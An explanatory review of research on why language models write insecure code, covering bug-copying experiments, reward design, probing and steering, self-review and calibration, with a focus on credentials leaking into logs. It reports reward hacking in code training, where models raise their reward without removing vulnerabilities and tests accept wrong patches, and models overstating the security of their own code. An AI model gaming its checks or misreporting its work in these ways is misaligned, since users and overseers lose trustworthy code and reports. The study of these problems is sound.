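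The researchers concluded that insecure code was, "at least in this case", an alignment issue, meaning that a model could do what the user wanted but did something else. The lack of a trend across model sizes only weakly supports this reading, because it would also appear if models of every size lacked the relevant knowledge or had all learned how often insecure code appears in their training data. The test covered only two settings, and the researchers called for a larger study of common vulnerabilities.

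Another experiment in the same paper gives better evidence, though it concerns ordinary bugs. For each of 30 HumanEval problems, Chen and colleagues wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as a loop that stopped one step too early. They gave the models a new problem preceded by three solved examples, either all correct or all buggy. In some runs they also told the models to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs.

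The models wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap grew with model size. The added instruction helped only a little. The models also did worse with no examples than with correct ones.

A good predictor of existing files would behave this way. A file that starts with careless code is more likely to continue with careless code, and a larger model should detect that pattern more reliably. The researchers predicted that a model would likewise complete "insecure code with insecure code", but this experiment did not test that.

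The researchers called the behaviour misaligned for two reasons. First, the models could write better code, as they did after correct examples. Second, the researchers assumed, without testing it, that the models could distinguish a user who wanted correct code from one who did not, because developers could easily train them to recognise the instruction. They thought it unlikely that the buggy examples had confused the models by being unlike their training data, because GitHub contains plenty of code with similar bugs.

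### Copying a vulnerability from the prompt

Newer models do not seem to copy vulnerabilities as readily as older ones. In *SoK*, a review of research on AI and code security, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran their own test on six models, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They picked 200 short C and C++ functions with known vulnerabilities of 75 types, along with the patched version of each function.

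The model's prompt contained either the vulnerable or the patched version of a function, with instructions to write a function for a different problem in the same programming style. A language model judged whether the new function had the same type of weakness as the vulnerable original.

| Model | After patched example | After vulnerable example |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.5% | 46.5% |
| o3 | 40.5% | 45.0% |
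| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.5% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3 | 45.5% | 48.0% |
| Llama 4 | 47.5% | 50.5% |
| Average | 45.4% | 48.7% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Wu, Li and colleagues concluded that models do not learn vulnerabilities from a single example. They reported similar results with other prompts, including one that required exactly the same coding patterns.

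The experiment makes a large effect unlikely, but it could easily have missed a modest one. With 200 functions in each condition, a single model's difference would have to be about ten percentage points to be significant. For all six models, the difference was in the direction that copying would predict. The review's text reports that an average of 47.8 functions per model had the weakness only after the vulnerable example, and 31.2 only after the patched one. Those counts imply a difference of about eight points, which doesn't match the 3.3 points in the results table.

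The judge is also unreliable. Elsewhere in the review, the same six models scored only 0.61 to 0.66 out of 1 at detecting known vulnerabilities, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Such errors make two groups look more alike than they are. If the judge caught 65% of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flagged 35% of the secure ones, a true difference of ten percentage points would look like three.

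The task also gave the models little opportunity to copy. A missing length check in a function that reads network packets may have no counterpart in a new function that solves a different problem. Asking for the next function in an insecure file is closer to the Codex experiment with its three buggy examples. The two results are compatible, but we can't tell from them whether post-training, model size or test design accounts for the difference.

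### What post-training rewards

Post-training can change the frequencies that a model learned from public code. In the simplest method, developers collect requests with good responses and train the model to predict the tokens of each response. The loss is the same as in pretraining, so the model moves towards the frequencies in those responses. If every example that uses AES uses it in GCM mode, the model will use GCM more often.

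The effect of this training depends on how the developers choose the answers. Chen and colleagues trained a version of Codex further on correctly implemented functions, and its score on HumanEval rose from 28.8% to 37.7%. A function can be correctly implemented in this sense and still be insecure, as the database search `find_item` was.

Example answers may also affect security even when they contain no code. Wu, Li and colleagues trained two models further on online comments, then ran automatic checkers on the Python code the models wrote. They report that vulnerabilities rose by 16% over the original models after training on ordinary comments and by 34% after training on toxic ones. If so, a model can write less secure code without seeing any new insecure code, which would not follow from the slogan about training data.

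However, these increases are weak evidence about security. For the smaller model, Llama 3.1, most of the extra warnings after toxic comments came from Pylint, a general checker of code quality. The rate of warnings from Bandit, which looks for security problems, rose in some versions and fell in one. The larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, solved only about 16% of the HumanEval problems before the extra training. In the study by Wu, Du and colleagues, a much smaller model from the same family solved about 80% of a stricter version of the test, so the 16% result may reflect a problem with the setup.

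Models are also trained on human ratings. People compare or score a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Raters can penalise a flaw that is visible in the answer, such as using MD5 to store passwords. But they usually read the code without trying to exploit it, and may prefer a login function with detailed logging because it looks easier to debug. When a flaw depends on context, as with `send`, it may not be visible in the answer.

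Chen and colleagues raised a similar concern in 2021. They suggested using human ratings to improve Codex, but warned that a capable, misaligned model trained on user approval might write code that looks good "even on careful inspection" but does something harmful. They were making a prediction about future models and had no experiment on ratings to support it.

The third common method is reinforcement learning from tests. The model writes programs, software runs them against unit tests, and training makes programs with higher rewards more likely. The reward is often the fraction of tests passed. Wu, Du and colleagues observe that researchers using this kind of method have mainly aimed for correct or efficient code and paid relatively little attention to security.

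Two login functions that are identical except for a debug line that logs the password would both pass the functional tests and receive a reward of 1.

In GRPO, a widely used training method, the model writes a group of programs for the same task, and each program's reward is compared with the group's average. Suppose the model writes eight login functions, earning 1 for each that passes the tests and 0 for each that fails. Six pass, and three of those six log the password. The average reward is 0.75, so each passing function is 0.25 above average and each failing function is 0.75 below. Training therefore reinforces the three leaking functions as much as the three safe ones. If all eight had passed, every reward would equal the average and the model would learn nothing from the group.

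Rewards from tests discourage insecure code when the flaw also makes a test fail. In the earlier search example, that would happen if a test included the item named "O'Reilly". These rewards can also favor insecure code if the secure version is harder to write and fails more often. In most cases, they neither encourage nor discourage logging secrets.

More thorough tests would help, but they are difficult to produce automatically. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examines training tasks whose tests accept a patch that behaves differently from the correct one. Language models wrote extra tests to reject such patches, and another model judged whether the new tests would work. Of the judge's 61 approvals that could be checked by running the test, 30 were wrong. Only one of the seven flawed tasks that the judge reported as repaired had actually been repaired.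 These patches were functionally wrong, and a patch that leaks secrets may be even harder to reject because its return values are all correct.

### Adding security to the reward

The direct remedy is to score security as well. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025) introduces REAL, which combines functional checks with static analysis. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) adds a weighted Bandit score to a functional score. In a small pilot, a version that also gave partial credit for incomplete solutions was the only one to pass any tests while producing no Bandit warnings.

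A larger comparison comes from Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*. They trained two Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, using this reward:

```
r = 0.5 × (fraction of unit tests passed) + 0.5 × (security score)
```

If the security score is 1 for safe code and 0 for unsafe code, the login function that works and keeps the password out of the log gets a reward of 1. A version that works but logs the password gets 0.5. A safe function that fails every test also gets 0.5, so the training signal depends on both whether the code works and whether it is safe.

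The researchers compared three sources for the security score: static analysis from REAL, a trained model's judgement from SecCodePRM, and their own system, FALCON. FALCON runs attacks on the program and uses fixed rules to look for signs of harm in the results, including the program's output and logs. The researchers also averaged the scores in pairs. The table shows the percentage of programs that were both functional and secure on tests kept out of training.

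| Security score | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| REAL (static analysis) | 38.75 | 57.13 |
| SecCodePRM (trained model) | 29.46 | 54.50 |
| FALCON (executed attacks) | 49.27 | 68.70 |
| REAL and SecCodePRM | 38.01 | 56.89 |
| FALCON and REAL | 57.25 | 70.87 |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 51.95 | 77.26 |

Every model's training reward rose steadily, so the reward was a poor guide to results on the separate tests. With the 3B model, the rewards from REAL and SecCodePRM kept rising while the share of programs that were both functional and secure fell. The models were apparently learning to score higher without removing the vulnerabilities. Averaging the two rewards did not help, but adding executed attacks to either one did.

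During training, FALCON gives a program full marks for security unless an attack produces a violation that its rules detect. This avoids punishing safe code, but it also gives full marks to a program with a leak that no attack triggers. To catch the leak in `send`, an attack would have to cause a request containing a credential to fail, then find the credential in the log. Le, Jang and colleagues also note that reusing the same attacks throughout training may encourage models to specialise in resisting them.

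None of the six versions rewarded unit tests alone, so the comparison doesn't show how much the security score added. Wu, Du and colleagues come closer to measuring this with their system, SecCoderX. They trained a model to judge whether code contains a given type of weakness and used its verdict as the security reward. Instead of running unit tests, they rewarded code that was similar in length and structure to the code-writing model's original answer, so that the model could not earn the security reward by deleting everything. They then repeated the training without the security reward. The results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, averaged over two security benchmarks, were as follows.

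| Version | Secure | Functionality score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 47.57 | 57.25 | 32.45 |
| Trained without the security reward | 48.08 | 59.69 | 33.21 |
| Trained with the full reward | 54.03 | 56.31 | 35.82 |

Without the security reward, the code became slightly more functional and its security barely changed. With it, security rose by about six points and functionality fell by about one. This fits the view that rewards for functionality leave security roughly where it was, although the evidence is indirect because it relies on a substitute for unit tests. A language model also judged functionality on one of the benchmarks.

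Wu, Du and colleagues infer that the models already had latent knowledge of secure coding and that the reward elicited it. Their training gave the models no secure solutions to imitate, only scores for their own programs. Since this kind of reinforcement learning increases the frequency of programs that a model already sometimes writes, the models must have been able to write at least some secure solutions. They could have done so without internally distinguishing secure from insecure code, so testing for that distinction requires different experiments.

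## Whether models recognise the insecure code they write

Language models can often identify vulnerabilities in finished code, including kinds they regularly write themselves. It is much less clear whether they recognise these vulnerabilities while writing the code. Researchers have looked for signs of this recognition inside small models, and have asked larger models to review their own programs and report their confidence in them.

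### Three meanings of "does not understand security"

Saying that a model "does not understand security" can mean three things. The model may never have learned that a certain kind of code is dangerous, or how to write a safe version. It may have learned this but not apply it while writing code. Or it may lack facts about the particular program, in which case even an expert with the same information could not tell which line is safe.

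A model could write `send`, the function that logs a request's headers, for any of three reasons. It may not have learned that an `Authorization` header carries a credential. It may have learned this, and explain it correctly when asked, but still write the logging line even with the billing client in its context window. Or it may have only the text of `send`, which doesn't show whether the billing client or the health check will call it.

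Different kinds of help should work in each case. If the model lacks the knowledge, it should fail to spot the flaw when asked directly, and naming the weakness should help little. If it has the knowledge but doesn't use it, a short reminder should be enough. If it lacks the facts, a reminder might make it mask headers everywhere, but it would need to see the caller to tell the two programs apart. One model can have all three problems on different tasks.

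### A security direction in Llama 3.1

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers, called an activation. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. Researchers often find that a property of the text, such as the language it is written in, corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations.

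Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, looked for a direction that corresponds to security. The team, from a Fraunhofer institute in Germany, took pairs of programs from a public dataset, each consisting of a vulnerable program and a corrected one. They showed the model both programs, labelled (A) and (B) in random order, and asked it to choose. Then they supplied each answer in turn and recorded the activation. With n pairs, the security direction at layer l is the difference between the two mean activations:

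```
v_l = (1/n) Σ_i [ a_l(pair i, secure answer) − a_l(pair i, insecure answer) ]
```

The two texts in each pair differ only in the answer letter. The secure program is (A) about half the time, so the effect of the letter itself roughly cancels out. Adding pairs beyond about 50 barely changed the direction.

At layer 15, the activations for secure and insecure answers formed clearly separate groups. The researchers concluded that early and late layers contribute little to this distinction. They also found that vulnerable programs clustered by type of vulnerability, such as memory errors and missing input checks. The paper's text places this clustering around layers 20 to 25, but in its measurements a simple classifier separated the types best at layer 14.

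The researchers computed a direction for functional correctness in the same way, using working programs and copies with subtle bugs. They compared the two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was 0.09 in Llama 2 and 0.02 in Llama 3.1, both general-purpose models. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.016, positive or negative, so the Llama 3.1 result is close to what chance would produce. The similarity was higher in three models built for code, between 0.19 and 0.44. A general-purpose model therefore seems to represent whether code is safe almost independently of whether it works.

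Wendlinger and colleagues conclude that models are "often aware" of vulnerabilities as they write them. They tested this by measuring how closely the activation at each token of a program aligned with the security direction. In their published example, a pair of password-hashing functions, the tokens with the most closely aligned activations were in the safe function, and those with activations pointing most strongly away were in the function that used MD5.

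This is weak evidence for the word "often", because the paper doesn't count how many vulnerable programs show the pattern. The measurement also may not show that the model recognised MD5 as insecure before choosing it. A model computes the activation at `md5` only after the software has picked that token and added it to the text, so the model may recognise the danger only then.

Steering is a better test because it checks whether the direction affects what the model writes. During generation, the researchers added the direction to the activations at one layer, or subtracted it:

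```
a_l ← a_l + α v_l        (α = 1 or α = −1)
```

When Llama 3.1 chose between answers (A) and (B), steering changed its choice most often at layers 13 to 15, and it was easier to push the model towards the insecure answer than towards the secure one. The researchers then steered six models on CodeGuard+, a set of 91 programming tasks with unit tests, and checked security with two static analysers. The table shows the percentage of programs that were both functional and secure.

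| Model | Direction subtracted | Unsteered | Direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 31.6 | 33.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.6 | 49.7 | 52.9 |
| Mistral | 37.1 | 44.2 | 48.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 47.3 | 52.8 | 60.3 |
| Code Llama | 42.9 | 42.1 | 48.2 |
| StarCoder2 | 42.2 | 45.5 | 46.4 |

The results for Mistral and DeepSeek-Coder were what one would expect if the direction influenced security. The evidence from Llama 3.1, which the researchers analysed in most detail, is less convincing. Adding the direction raised the score by about three points, and random vectors of the same length did not raise it. But subtracting the direction also raised the score slightly, and the secure share of working programs hardly changed (61.5% to 61.9%). Most of the gain seems to have come from more programs working.

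### Decodable information that the model may not use

In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, Yan and Yao (2026) directly tested which parts of the instruction-tuned version of the same model affect security. They had the model write many solutions to Python tasks, labelled each as safe or vulnerable with CodeQL, and built 9,342 pairs covering five weaknesses. Then they trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the label from the model's activations. At the best layer for each weakness, the probes were 71% to 87% accurate.

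The researchers also examined attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 of them. To measure a head's influence, they set its output to zero and fed the model a safe and a vulnerable program for the same task:

```
δ = (mean log-probability of the safe program's tokens)
    − (mean log-probability of the vulnerable program's tokens)

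Δ = (δ without the head) − (δ with the head)
```

If Δ is negative, removing the head weakened the model's preference for the safe program, so the head had been promoting safe code. For each weakness, Yan and Yao calculated Δ for the 256 heads whose activations gave the most accurate probes. A head's rank by probe accuracy had almost no correlation with Δ (between −0.07 and 0.02). The most influential head for each weakness ranked between about 65th and 250th by probe accuracy.

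A probe can succeed by reading information that the model doesn't use. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for safe code and −1 for vulnerable code, but the next layer uses only the second number. A probe that reads the first number will classify the code correctly every time, but changing that number won't affect what the model writes.

Something similar could easily happen with code. Python's `pickle.loads`, unlike `json.loads`, can run an attacker's commands while it reads data. A model has to keep track of which function it has called in order to write the rest of the program correctly. A probe trained on CodeQL's labels can therefore learn that activations typical of `pickle` usually go with the label "vulnerable", even if the model doesn't associate `pickle` with danger. Yan and Yao also averaged the activations over the whole program, so their probes could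 use information from after the model had written the flaw.

The near-zero correlation has limits. It covers only the 256 heads with the best probes, which leaves less variation to correlate. It also uses the sign of Δ, so if accurate heads had strong effects in both directions, these could cancel out. Removing one head at a time also misses cases where another head performs the same function.

The steering results support the same conclusion more directly. Yan and Yao added a safety direction either at the heads with the best probes or at those with the most influence. This often made programs stop working, so in a third version they added a correctness direction at other heads. They computed that direction from safe programs that worked and safe programs that didn't. Each cell below gives the percentage of programs that CodeQL flagged as vulnerable, then the percentage that GPT-4.1 judged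 functional.

| Weakness | Unsteered | Best-probe heads | Most influential heads | Safety and correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9 / 72.9 | 34.3 / 77.1 | 27.1 / 54.3 | 30.0 / 61.4 |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9 / 90.2 | 52.9 / 90.2 | 17.6 / 78.4 | 3.9 / 82.3 |
| Code injection | 51.0 / 25.5 | 45.1 / 25.5 | 33.3 / 9.8 | 37.2 / 27.5 |
| Unchecked certificates | 5.9 / 41.2 | 9.8 / 55.2 | 7.8 / 60.8 | 7.8 / 60.8 |
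| Unsafe deserialisation | 64.7 / 58.8 | 23.5 / 70.6 | 19.6 / 54.9 | 0.0 / 94.1 |

In cross-site scripting, a website serves its visitors a script that an attacker supplied. Steering the heads with the best probes did almost nothing for this weakness, while steering the influential heads cut the vulnerability rate by two thirds. Both methods worked for unsafe deserialisation, the `pickle` problem. Nothing had much effect on path traversal, in which an attacker reaches files outside the intended folder.

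These figures probably overstate the benefit of steering somewhat. Each weakness had only 51 or 70 test tasks, and the researchers chose the steering strengths on those same tasks. When they chose the settings on separate data, steering still beat the unsteered model on four of the five weaknesses. CodeQL both labelled the data used to compute the safety direction and scored the final code, so steering may partly make the model avoid what CodeQL detects. The abstract reports an average reduction in vulnerability of 26.9 points, but the results table gives 26.1. The higher figure seems to count the small increase for certificates as a decrease.

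Still, the safety direction came from programs the model wrote itself. For cross-site scripting and deserialisation, Llama 3.1 could evidently write safe code much more often than it did. This is evidence against lack of ability as the main reason for those two weaknesses. It doesn't show that the model recognised its insecure code, because CodeQL, not the model, identified which programs were safe.

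### Asking models to review their own code

Another approach is to show a model a program it wrote and ask whether the code is vulnerable. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) did this as part of a larger study of seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote programs for 500 prompts, and on average 55.8% of the programs were vulnerable, ranging from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o.

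This high rate is partly due to the prompts. They describe ordinary tasks, but Blain and Noiseux chose them from five areas where mistakes cause vulnerabilities: memory allocation, integer arithmetic, authentication, cryptography and input handling. One prompt asks for a C function that reads n integers and returns them in a newly allocated array. The average rate was 87% for integer arithmetic and 25% for cryptography, so a different mix of prompts would have given a different overall rate.

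The detector matters too. Blain and Noiseux run the company that makes it. It looks for suspicious patterns and then uses Z3, a program that solves logical constraints, to search for an input that triggers the fault. Z3 found such an input for 1,055 of the programs, a little over half of those flagged. A typical finding is this line of C:

```c
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

An `int` usually takes four bytes. If n is 2³⁰ + 1, the program needs 2³² + 4 bytes, but a 32-bit number can't hold that value and wraps around to 4. The program then allocates room for one integer and tries to store over a billion. The arithmetic is correct, but the proof lets n take any value, while in a real program the caller may limit n to 100. On a 64-bit computer, this product doesn't wrap around either. By the earlier definition this is a context-dependent vulnerability, and the detector counts it as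 present whenever the function itself has no check.

In a smaller test with 50 prompts and five models, the researchers added an instruction to follow good security practice and guard against integer overflow. The vulnerability rate fell from 64.8% to 60.8%, or ten fewer vulnerable programs out of 250. Mistral Large's rate fell by 12 points, while Llama 3.3's rose by 2 points, or one program. Memory allocation code hardly improved.

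Blain and Noiseux took 89 programs whose flaws Z3 had confirmed and asked the models that wrote them for a security review. The models identified 70 of the programs (78.7%) as vulnerable. Blain and Noiseux conclude that the models have the knowledge but fail to apply it without being asked.

However, all 89 programs were vulnerable, so a model that flagged every program would have scored 100%. Mistral Large did flag all 17 of its own. Other studies suggest that false alarms are common. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) gave six newer models single functions to judge, and the models wrongly flagged 15% to 46% of the safe ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% of the vulnerable functions but also flagged 43% of the safe ones. The researchers have an interest in this result because they develop a competing security model, and a single function is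 often too little to judge by. Still, the gap between Sonnet's two rates is large enough to show real knowledge of vulnerabilities. The 78.7% figure can't show this alone because there is no false-alarm rate to compare it with.

### Naming the weakness

If a model has security knowledge that it doesn't use, naming the relevant weakness in the prompt should help a lot, and naming an unrelated one should not. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, using four open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. A separate model read each task and predicted which CWE weaknesses might arise. The researchers then added the standard descriptions of those weaknesses to the prompt, with advice on avoiding them.

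The models wrote safe programs 33.9% of the time when given a general instruction to write secure code, 44.2% when given descriptions of randomly chosen weaknesses, and 91.2% when given descriptions of the relevant ones. When they were given only the numbers and names of the relevant weaknesses, with no advice, 88.0% of the programs were safe. A name such as "SQL injection" doesn't explain how to write a parameterised query, so the models must already have learned most of the repairs.

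They may have been worse at working out which repair a task needed, since another model did that for them. When each model had to diagnose and revise its own draft, only 54.9% of the programs were safe. For these small models, knowing how to avoid a weakness and noticing when it is relevant seem to be separate abilities.

Xu and colleagues also tested six commercial models available in August 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and ran further tests on open models. The first row of the table gives the percentage of programs that a classifier judged safe. The other rows give the percentage of tasks for which a program passed both functional and security tests.

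| Test | No security instruction | General instruction | Relevant weaknesses named |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberNative, six commercial models | 21.8 | 84.3 | 95.4 |
| CWEval, six open models, best of ten attempts | 49.7 | 61.9 | 69.6 |
| BaxBench, Gemma 4 31B, one attempt | 33.8 | 37.3 | 42.2 |

The jump from 21.8% to 84.3% is much larger than the four points in Blain and Noiseux's test, partly because some CyberNative tasks explicitly ask for unsafe code, such as using `strcpy` to copy a long string into a short buffer. A model may follow such a request even if it has learned that the result is dangerous, and a security instruction gives it a reason not to. The score also comes from a small classifier that the researchers trained on the same dataset. The classifier agreed with human labels on 83.8% of a sample of generated programs, and it may give some credit for code that only looks careful.

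The gains are smaller on the other two tests, which run the code. BaxBench tests models by having them write complete web applications and then attacking those applications. Naming the weaknesses raised the score there by only about eight points. Knowledge that models have but don't use therefore seems to explain a large share of the failures on short tasks where a familiar mistake is easy to make, and a smaller share in whole applications.

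Some models apparently use this knowledge without any reminder. *SecReason* (2026) examined the reasoning that models write before their final code and found that they repair some vulnerabilities at that stage.

### Whether confidence tracks security

A model that recognised its own vulnerabilities should be less confident in the programs that contain them. Siddiq and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next. The models wrote 36,000 programs for 100 Python tasks, and after each one the researchers asked the model for the probability that its code was secure. They summarised the mismatch with the expected calibration error. To calculate it, they sorted the N programs into ten groups by stated confidence, with n_b programs in group b:

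```
ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × | (share of group b that is secure) − (mean confidence in group b) |
```

GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemini were all too confident that their programs were secure. GPT-4o-mini's error was about 0.46, Qwen3-Coder-Next's was 0.41 and Gemini's was 0.25. A model would have an error of 0.46 if it always gave a 60% probability that its programs were secure when only 14% were. A third of GPT-4o-mini's output consisted of insecure programs that it had rated at least 80% likely to be secure.

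The researchers also tested the probabilities that the models assigned to their own tokens, but these were a very poor guide, with an error of about 0.80 for both GPT-4o-mini and Gemini. The training loss makes these probabilities reflect how common a continuation is, and insecure code can be common.

However, the scoring inflates the errors. In their question, the researchers asked the model to assume that its code passed the functional tests, but they counted any program that failed those tests as insecure. When they looked only at programs that passed, the models were still overconfident, but the error was between 31% and 39% lower, at 0.29 for both GPT-4o-mini and Qwen and 0.15 for Gemini.

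A poorly calibrated model may still be able to tell its secure programs from its insecure ones. If it gave 90% to every secure program and 70% to every insecure one, it would be badly calibrated but would separate them perfectly. A model that gave 14% to everything would be well calibrated without distinguishing between them at all. The calibration error shows that nobody should take the stated probabilities at face value, but it is little evidence of whether the model recognises particular flaws.

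Siddiq and colleagues repeated the test on 125 repairs to real projects, where the model saw only part of the code. The error rose to about 0.7 for all three models. Repairs that didn't build counted as insecure, but the error was still about 0.5 among those that did. For GPT-4o-mini, the reported figures imply that average confidence rose from about 54% on the small tasks to 86% on the real projects, although the model had less of the relevant information and a similar share of its code was secure. The comparison isn't exact, because in the second set of tasks the model was told which vulnerability to fix.

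The study also shows that a model's failure to fix a flaw doesn't mean it failed to recognise it. When asked for repairs that preserved functionality, none of the models successfully replaced a dangerous function such as `pickle`. They kept the call and added superficial checks. When the prompt identified the problem and explicitly allowed changes that broke compatibility, GPT-4o-mini removed 35% of these vulnerabilities and Gemini 42%, though the programs often stopped working. Qwen removed almost none.

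### Finding flaws in other people's software

The strongest evidence that models don't write insecure code simply because they lack knowledge comes from their ability to find vulnerabilities. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human help. An earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, had found about 500 in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

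Axios reported that Mythos Preview, unlike earlier models, could also write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to attack a system. A working exploit is better evidence of knowledge than a correct answer in a review, because a model can't produce one by calling everything vulnerable. The model has to work out which input triggers the flaw and what the program will do next. Outsiders could check little of this at first. Anthropic said it could not responsibly publish the details because over 99% of the flaws had no patch yet.

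A model that can find vulnerabilities can still write vulnerable code, because searching and writing are very different tasks. A request to find flaws tells the model what to look for. The model can then read the surrounding code, run the program and try thousands of inputs, and finding one flaw is useful even if it misses many others. A model that overlooked nine flaws out of ten could still find thousands in the world's operating systems and browsers. A request to write code usually describes only what the program should do, and a single overlooked flaw can make the whole program vulnerable.

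A general lack of security knowledge is therefore a poor explanation for insecure code from the best current models. The Mythos results are much weaker evidence about small models, and they don't show how often Mythos Preview itself writes vulnerable code. Both interpretability studies used open models with at most 16 billion parameters, mostly from 2023 and 2024, and larger models may not represent security in the same way.

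### What this leaves open about logged secrets

None of these studies reports a separate result for secrets in logs. Neither Yan and Yao's five weaknesses nor Blain and Noiseux's five categories include a logging flaw. The closest result is for log injection, one of the weaknesses in CodeGuard+. For that weakness, Wendlinger and colleagues found that the steered Llama 3.1 wrote an average of 9.7 working programs out of ten per task, but none were secure.

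Their method would also run into trouble with `send`. It compares the activations for a secure text with those for an insecure one, but `send` is the same text in the health check and in the billing client. If the context window contains nothing else, then at every layer

```
a_l(send, for the health check) − a_l(send, for the billing client) = 0
```

The model's activations can differ between the two programs only if the context window contains something that distinguishes them, such as the caller. Otherwise, no probe could tell the programs apart, and steering towards "security" would change both in the same way.

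A direct test would give a model each caller in turn, followed by the same unfinished logging line. Researchers could check whether the activations just before `request.headers` distinguish the two programs, and then whether altering those activations changes how the model completes the line. If the activations distinguished the programs but altering them had no effect, the model would contain information about the caller that it did not use to complete the line. None of the studies above included this test.

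## Why keeping credentials out of logs is hard to learn

Safe logging is harder to learn than, for example, parameterised database queries, for four reasons. The code that a model sees may not show whether a line leaks a secret, and public code rarely marks leaking lines as mistakes. Users also want detailed logs, and secrets often reach a log through error messages or printed objects in which nothing is called `password`. These problems are largely separate, so solving one may not solve the others.

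### Missing information

Suppose a model has to complete the same logging line in 1,000 programs. Everything in its context window is identical in all of them, and the obvious completion prints a whole object, such as `request.headers`. The object is harmless in 950 of the programs and contains a credential in the other 50. The model's probabilities depend only on its parameters and the text it receives, so they are the same in all 1,000 cases. If it prints the object with probability a and otherwise leaves it out, the expected results are

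```
leaks                                = 50a
harmless programs with a poorer log  = 950(1 − a)
```

Always printing the object causes 50 leaks, while never printing it removes a useful detail from 950 logs. Printing it at random half the time causes 25 leaks and removes the detail from 475 logs, on average. A larger model or more training can change the probability of printing the object, but no probability makes both numbers zero.

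The model could avoid these leaks by never printing the object. If a leak does C times as much harm as a missing detail, the total harm is 50aC + 950(1 − a), which is lowest at a = 0 whenever C is greater than 19. A stolen credential could easily do more harm than 19 missing details, so leaving the object out would often be the better policy for all 1,000 programs. But the next-token prediction objective doesn't include C. If 900 of the 1,000 original developers printed the object, the ideal predictor gives that completion a probability of 0.9, which implies 45 leaks.

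A coding agent can open the file that defines the object or search the repository for the code that calls the function, and then the 1,000 contexts are no longer identical. Most of the argument therefore doesn't apply to an agent working on a complete project.

The agent still has to decide whether to open a file before it knows what the file contains. If it checked every program in the example, it would make 20 checks for each leak it prevented, and 19 of them would find nothing. If it checked a random 60% of the programs, it would still cause 20 of the 50 leaks, even if it never misread a file. It could do better by using clues, such as a folder called `billing`, to choose which programs to check.

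The agent often has no access to a file that contains facts such as the production log level or who can read the logs. It also can't read callers that nobody has written yet. It could ask the user, but the user may not know either. Or it could assume the worst and log less, which lowers the risk of leaks but makes the logs less useful.

### Missing labels

Even when the context contains the answer, the model must have learned to use it. Learning this is easier if something marks the mistakes in the training data, such as a failed test, a bug report or a reviewer's comment. A log line that leaks a credential usually has no such label. It looks like good practice when it has a sensible severity level, a clear message and a relevant variable. It also passes the unit tests that supply many of the rewards in post-training.

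People rarely comment on logging when they review code. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,550 pull requests from coding agents with 3,276 from people, in 81 popular open-source repositories. A pull request is a proposed change that a project's members can review before accepting it. About 2.2% of the pull requests in each group received a review comment about logging. Even among those that changed logging statements, only about 6% did. Automated reviewers wrote three quarters of the comments on the agents' logging.

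Contributors nevertheless revised logging often. When a pull request introduced logging changes, a later commit (a saved set of changes) altered the logging again in 77.2% of cases for agents and 81.6% for people. Most of these revisions had no review comment explaining them. Unless the commit message gave the reason, training data from the project's history would include the old and new log lines but no indication of whether the old one had exposed a secret, used the wrong severity level or contained a spelling mistake.

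People made 72.5% of the later changes to the agents' logging statements. That count includes every kind of edit, whether or not the original line was faulty, so it is not enough to support Ouatiti and colleagues' description of these people as "silent janitors" who repair what the agents leave behind. People also made 99.5% of the later changes in human pull requests, and they revised their own logging slightly more often than anyone revised the agents'.

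Labeled examples of security faults are even scarcer. SecLogging, which Yuan and colleagues built from reports filed between 2019 and 2025, has 101 issues. More faults are certainly known, but this is a small set of examples for a fault that can occur in almost any program.

Some evidence suggests that labels affect which faults models notice. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (Sajadi, Le and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 warned about vulnerabilities when answering 300 questions from Stack Overflow, a programming question-and-answer site. Each question contained vulnerable code but did not mention security.

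People on the site had already pointed out the security problem in half of the questions. Nobody had done so in the other half, and the researchers also rewrote that code and replaced variable names with dummies such as `VAR_0`. The models warned about security in 30% of answers to the first group and 13.7% of answers to the second. For code that CodeQL had flagged as CWE-532, they warned in 32 of 87 answers in the first group and 1 of 18 in the second.

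The drop is consistent with models learning to recognise a fault from people who point it out, but the new variable names could explain it equally well, because a name like `VAR_0` doesn't show that the variable holds a password. The second group also contained only six questions about logged secrets, and the three models that answered them are now more than two years old.

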